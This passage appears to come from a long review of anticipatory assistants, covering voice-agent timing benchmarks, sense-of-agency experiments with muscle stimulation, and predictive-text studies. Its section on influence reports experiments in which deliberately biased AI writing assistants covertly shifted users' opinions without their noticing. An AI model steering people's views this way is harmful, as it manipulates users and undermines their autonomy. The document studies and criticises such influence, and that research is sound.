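A model that guesses before the evidence appears gets no credit for the guess and a penalty for a false answer. Once the evidence appears, the credit for a correct answer falls steadily to zero at the end of the window, which closes when the next question arrives. The same delay therefore loses more credit when the next question comes sooner. In one video, a refrigerator's energy label becomes readable at 4:11 and the window closes at 5:01, so an answer ten seconds late loses 20 per cent of the credit. If the next question had come after 20 seconds,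 the same delay would have lost half.

The main score gives no credit for an unfinished answer, so Lu and colleagues scored the 192 interrupted answers separately. A language model judged whether the words already spoken were correct and useful, without penalizing what was missing. The researchers also measured how often and for how long each model kept talking after being interrupted.

| Model | Said nothing | Usefulness of what it said, from 0 to 1 | Talked past the interruption, when it spoke | Average overrun, when it spoke |
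|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 54% | 0.57 | 83% | 10.1 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 86% | 0.37 | 41% | 0.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 71% | 0.36 | 42% | 0.6 s |
| AURA | 79% | 0.29 | 60% | 1.9 s |

MiniCPM-o gave the most useful partial answers but was the worst at stopping. Gemini rarely talked for long after an interruption, mainly because it rarely said anything. When a user asked for 11 kitchen rules and then interrupted, Gemini had given little more than an introduction, which scored 0.20. Qwen had read out several rules, which scored 0.85, and it kept talking for less than half a second after the interruption.

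A score for partial answers should depend on what the person would do after hearing only that part. Half a list of kitchen rules is still useful, but a caller who hears "Your appointment is on Thursday" and interrupts before "unless you need a blood test" may be worse off than one who heard nothing.

### Recorded speech, simulated partners and live people

OmniInteract uses recordings, which give every model the same input and are easy to rerun. They work well for testing whether a model starts too early or misses its turn. But the person in a recording can't react to the model. If a model interrupts after "New York", the recorded caller still says "no, Boston" at the same moment. A live caller might stop, repeat the whole request or hang up, so recordings can't be used to measure how much harm the interruption did.

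Simulated partners do react, but not always as people would. Bogavelli and colleagues check each simulated call before scoring it, and had to rerun 12 per cent, almost always because the caller had departed from the assigned behaviour. They also settle the caller's choices in advance so that every trial has a clear right answer. The callers are therefore never undecided, so the test can't show what happens when an agent proposes Thursday to someone who hasn't chosen a day.

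Zheng and colleagues compared their simulated users with 45 people who used the same cooking simulator. Both groups made remarks of similar length, but the simulated users spoke to the assistant much more often. The researchers suggest this happened because the program asked the simulated users too often whether they wanted to speak. An assistant tuned on such users might wait for questions that a real cook wouldn't ask.

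A simulated partner can also hide an assistant's weakness by adapting to it, as the simulated melody player did when its notes followed a poor accompanist's chords. Simulation can still be of some use in predicting what people want. The automatic quality scores from Zheng and colleagues agreed with participants' preferences in 78.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

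Live tests are the only direct way to find out how much trouble a wrong guess causes, but they are slow and expensive, and the people in them differ and improve with practice. It is reasonable to start with recordings to reject agents that interrupt constantly, then use simulated callers to find rare failures, and finally use live people to measure the effort of using the few agents that remain.

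### A test for wrong anticipations

None of these tests measures all three things a designer needs to know about anticipation: how often the assistant guesses wrong, how serious the consequences are, and how hard the person has to work to correct the mistake. A test of the clinic's voice agent could measure all three as follows.

1. Write requests in sets with the same opening. Every caller says "I'd like to move my appointment to Thursday" and pauses, but some have finished, some will add "no, Friday", and some will ask for a different doctor. The agent can't know from the opening which caller it has.
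2. Have each caller write down what they want before the call, so that accepting the agent's suggestion doesn't count as proof that it guessed right.
3. Give callers two versions of the same agent in random order. One may act on partial input, and the other waits until the caller has confirmed the request.
4. Record the time of every search, spoken promise and booking, along with the words the agent had received by then.
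5. After the call, compare each early action with what the caller wrote down and with what the agent finally did.

The test should report wrong early actions both as a share of all early actions and as a share of all calls. An agent that acts early twice and is wrong once has an error rate of 50 per cent by the first measure, but its rate by the second may be very low.

The test should separately measure two kinds of harm from a mistimed action: the time lost compared with a version of the assistant that waits, and whatever remains after the call, such as a wrong booking, a fee, or a private detail sent to another company. It should measure the caller's effort by the number of extra words and turns needed to correct the agent, the number of attempts, and the caller's own rating of the trouble. It must also count mistakes the caller never noticed, because these add nothing to the measured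 effort but may do the most harm.

The mix of callers strongly affects the result. Suppose the early agent books at every pause, saves 1.5 seconds when it is right, and delays the caller by 12 seconds when it is wrong. If 5 callers in 100 change the day, it saves 82.5 seconds in total. If 50 do, it loses 525 seconds. It breaks even when about 11 per cent change the day. A test set of mostly hesitant speech, like the recordings in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, would therefore make this agent look much worse than a set of fluent requests would. Reporting results separately for each kind of caller would let a clinic apply them to its own mix.

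The test also needs enough calls to find rare mistakes. If an agent makes no wrong bookings in 100 calls, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 calls without a mistake. Because that is a lot of live calls, most would have to be simulated, with live calls used to measure the effort.

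The same design would work for other assistants if effort were measured differently. For captions, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues already count how many words the system deletes per word of final text. This measures how much the captions changed, but a reader might miss one important correction and barely notice ten small ones. A live test could ask readers about the sentences that changed, to see whether they remember the corrected version or the first one.

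## What early action does to the person's control

An assistant that does exactly what a person wanted, but slightly before the person would have done it, can leave them feeling that they didn't do it themselves. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the *sense of agency*. An assistant can also change what people do without affecting their sense of agency, and this influence is harder to detect.

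### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate each action afterwards, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). But Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) point out in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* that people tend to take credit for good results, so they also used an indirect measure, *intentional binding*. When people deliberately press a button and hear a tone soon afterwards, the two events seem closer together in time than they were.

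In the first experiment, 48 people heard a tone 250 ms after the press and read the times of both events from a clock with a fast-moving hand. They placed the press 36 ms later and the tone 86 ms earlier than when they judged each event alone, so the gap seemed about half its real length. The tone also seemed early after an electrical tingle that caused no movement, so the shift in the press is the better sign of a deliberate action.

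### How early a machine can move a finger

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested how early help can come and still feel like one's own action. Twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Electrodes on the forearm could contract a muscle and make the finger tap by itself, a technique called *electrical muscle stimulation*. The pulse came at a random time, from 200 ms before the target appeared to 400 ms after.

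When the pulse coincided with the target, the average rating was 1.25 out of 7. When it came about 300 ms later, close to people's normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but the pulse saved almost no time. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings in between:

felt control = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

Felt control, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls as the machine gains more time over the person's normal reaction. It is 0.65 for a gain of 40 ms, 0.49 for 80 ms and 0.20 for 160 ms. Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of 80 ms as an equal compromise between speed and control, although people lose about half their feeling of control at that point.

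In a second experiment, 12 other people received the pulse at the recommended time. When they relaxed and let the machine move the finger, they rated their control 1.1 on average. When they also tried to tap, their ratings were significantly higher, though still lower than when they tapped unaided and felt only a tingle. The pulse came at the same time in both cases, so felt control depends on the person's intention as well as the timing.

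Later work suggests a smaller margin. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, repeated the test on 18 people with a more precise touch sensor. They settled on a gain of 40 ms, which kept 15 of the 18 above the halfway point. They attribute the lower figure to the better sensor, but they also set a stricter standard. The earlier figure of 80 ms came from an average curve, and many individuals would fall below half at that gain. After training at the 40 ms timing, people reacted about 8 ms faster just after taking the device off. This didn't happen when the pulses had come much earlier or too late to help.

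The indirect measure gives less clear results. Nagai and colleagues tried six timings on 17 people and found significant binding of the press at only one. With six tests, at least one would look significant by chance about a quarter of the time. People also didn't report feeling more in control at that timing than at most of the others.

### When the person has a choice

Everyone in the tapping task always wanted to tap, so the machine could act early but could not trigger the wrong action. *Whose Touch Is This?* (Tajima et al., 2022) tested 15 people on questions with two possible answers, one for each hand, and stimulated either the correct hand or the wrong one. When the stimulation matched the person's own choice, people felt more responsible for correct answers than for wrong ones. When it didn't match, how much control they felt depended sharply on whether the person or the machine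 had touched the screen first.

*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when to help. Twelve people had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. One system sent a pulse at a fixed time, whatever the person intended. The other waited for electrical activity in the person's own muscle, which begins shortly before the finger moves.

| | Fixed timing | Waiting for the muscle signal |
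|---|---|---|
| Felt control when the person should tap (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Felt control when the person should keep still (1–7) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50% | 89% |
| Reaction time (258 ms in practice without help) | 232 ms | 242 ms |

The system with fixed timing saved 26 ms. Waiting for the person cut the saving to 16 ms but let people decide not to act. With fixed timing, they could rarely resist the pulse, and three of the 12 said they lost interest in the task, including one who "just stopped paying attention".

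A voice agent that prepares a booking early but sends it only when the caller says yes follows the same pattern. But the figure of 40 or 80 ms doesn't apply here, because it comes from finger movements, and a caller may take several seconds to choose a day.

### Suggestions that change what they predict

Predictive text offers the words a person is most likely to type next. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested whether it also makes people more likely to type those words. In their study, 109 people wrote 1,308 photo captions on three versions of a phone keyboard. One always showed three suggested words, one showed them only when the program's confidence in them was fairly high, and one never showed them. A word counted as predictable if it was among the program's top three predictions before the person typed its first letter, whether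 or not the keyboard showed them.

| | Never shown | Shown when confident | Always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words per caption | 7.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable words per caption | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Share of words that were predictable | 55% | 57% | 61% |
| Captions left with a typing error | 73 | 27 | 24 |
| Times people picked it as most helpful | 20 | 101 | 206 |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when suggestions were always visible (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). This also makes the program look more accurate than it is. It would correctly predict 61 per cent of the words in captions written with suggestions, but only 55 per cent in captions written without them.

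Arnold and colleagues think some suggestions lead people to skip a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" and taps it, so "green" never appears. In 69 per cent of the captions written without suggestions, they found at least one place where this could have happened.

Hiding the less confident suggestions didn't clearly solve the problem. People used slightly more unpredictable words than when suggestions were always visible, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A higher confidence threshold reduces wrong guesses, but a confident guess can still replace what the person was going to write.

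Longer suggestions seem to have similar effects. In an experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. When they had the suggestion, their wording, sentence structure and sentiment were closer to the AI's. These effects were small to moderate (0.29 to 0.44 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores), and similarity of meaning didn't rise significantly. Most of the change came from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer. The effects were smaller in a creative task, where it offered only a framework.

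### Influence that people don't notice

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how suggestions affect people as they write. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant deliberately biased for or against it. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused, typically for two seconds. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

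Writers often hadn't finished forming their own ideas when a suggestion appeared. They judged whether they agreed with it, then developed the idea it had given them. Topics raised in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control, because they could edit anything.

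The effect can extend to opinions. An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch used the same question with more than 1,500 people. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people writing without AI. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two further experiments with 2,582 people. After writing with biased suggestions, participants expressed attitudes closer to the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

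Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes on issues such as the death penalty by about half a point on a five-point scale. Williams-Ceci explains in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes shifted even when the researchers included people who hadn't accepted any suggestions. Most people didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views.

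Researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the results don't show how large a shift an ordinary autocomplete causes. Still, people in the writing experiments felt in control while the assistant changed what they said, unlike people in the tapping task, who felt they had lost control of an action they wanted to take. A designer who collects only ratings of control, as the studies of musicians did, could therefore miss the kind of influence found in the writing experiments.

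### From writing to speech and live action

None of these writing experiments involved a voice agent, and the effects could be stronger or weaker in speech. They could be stronger because a caller can't ignore a spoken proposal as easily as a writer can ignore a grey suggestion and change the sentence later. It is hard to keep thinking about dates while an agent says "I have Thursday at ten", and the caller may have to interrupt to reject it. But a caller who has already chosen Friday may be less affected, because they have a definite answer to compare with the proposal, whereas Bhat and colleagues' writers were still working out what to say.

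The writing studies are therefore most relevant to callers who are undecided. In Bhat and colleagues' study, a two-second pause triggered the suggestions, and a voice agent could easily mistake a pause that long for the end of the caller's turn. In both cases, the system may be contributing while the person is still deciding.

Kasahara and colleagues cite an experiment by Limerick in which people felt less in control when they used voice input than when they used a keyboard. A voice agent that interrupts may reduce that feeling of control further.

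In music, a chord from the assistant can change the next note the musician plays, just as a suggested word can change a sentence. In driving, the assistant's influence can build up over many trips as people come to rely on the car.

### Who gets cut off most

Early action based on pauses affects some people much more than others. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) examined how often voice assistants stopped listening before people who stutter had finished. Cut-offs were more common among people with more *blocks*, in which speech stops and the speaker may produce only an inaudible gasp. The correlation was 0.64 across 41 people, compared with 0.48 for interjections such as "um" and 0.44 for repeated parts of words.

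A stuttering block can sound like the silence at the end of a command, so a detector that relies on silence does badly at telling them apart. The researchers tested three settings that waited longer, and all of them greatly reduced cut-offs. The middle one brought the cut-off rate for people who stutter below 3 per cent, the target for the general population.

Even 3 per cent is a lot in a long conversation. If each turn has an independent 3 per cent chance of a cut-off, a caller who speaks 20 times has a 46 per cent chance of at least one. An average can also hide large differences between callers. Suppose an agent cuts off 95 callers in 1.5 per cent of their turns and five callers in 30 per cent. Its overall rate is 2.9 per cent, so it meets the target, but those five callers may find it unusable.

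People speaking a second language also pause to find words, though not necessarily where or for as long as people who stutter do. Speak reported that interruptions fell by almost 80 per cent for its language learners, but that is a relative figure, and it could describe a fall from roughly 50 to 10 per cent or from 5 to 1 per cent. Developers should publish the actual interruption rate for each group of speakers, along with the delay.

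### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence most directly supports a longer wait for people who pause often. A longer wait slows replies, so it works better as a setting for those who need it than as a rule for everyone. In OpenAI's Realtime service, the developer chooses how soon the system replies, and someone calling a clinic may never learn that the setting exists. The agent could instead offer more time at the start of the call, or wait longer after interrupting someone once.

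Some evidence also supports stopping as soon as the person resumes. HiThink Turn stopped sooner when it could act on an unfinished interruption, although that test measured response times, not how callers felt. Tanaka and colleagues found that felt control was much higher when the person's own signal determined whether the machine acted. But stopping helps only if the agent hasn't done anything it can't undo.

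Showing a plan before it takes effect gives the person a chance to object, and most of the musicians who tried ReaLJam chose to see the coming chords. But a visible plan is also a suggestion, which should do little harm to a caller checking a booking they have already decided on but could steer a pianist who is still looking for a melody. Warnings don't seem to prevent this kind of influence. Particle.news reports that telling people about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift in their attitudes.

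*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes making the person take part in each step. In one scenario, a writer asks for a more engaging introduction to a book. The program gives her an empty box and suggests a few words at a time instead of writing the introduction for her. When it offers "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", she realises that she hasn't decided what should be engaging about the book. The scenario illustrates the proposal but doesn't test it. Arnold and colleagues' results suggest that choosing from short suggestions would still make her wording more predictable.

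A voice agent that has said "Thursday" to a caller who wanted Friday should correct itself aloud, as an interpreter would. If it has only searched for Thursday and discarded the results, announcing the mistake would take time and might confuse the caller. An experiment could compare callers' trust and sense of control with and without such announcements.

Developers could also publish rules on when their assistants may interrupt or act early. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior" and says the company wants more people to be able to understand and help shape AI. Useful rules would specify how long an assistant waits, which actions need a clear yes, and what it does after a wrong guess, because a general promise to follow the user's wishes gives little guidance while the user is still expressing them.

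All these remedies can also take away help that people value. Arnold and colleagues' participants chose the keyboard that always showed suggestions ten times as often as the one that never did. They found writing with suggestions less tiring and left fewer errors in their captions. Slower typists gained the most speed. Even in the muscle-stimulation study by Tanaka and colleagues, seven of the 12 people described feeling that they were working with the device, and one said it was "amplifying my intention". An assistant that asked for approval at every step would lose much of this benefit.

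People's preferences are good evidence about effort, which they can feel, but weaker evidence about influence, which they often don't notice. Faster typing may justify losing the word "green" from a photo caption. An assistant needs a stronger justification for supplying the next point in someone's argument about the death penalty, even if the writer is happy to accept the suggestion.
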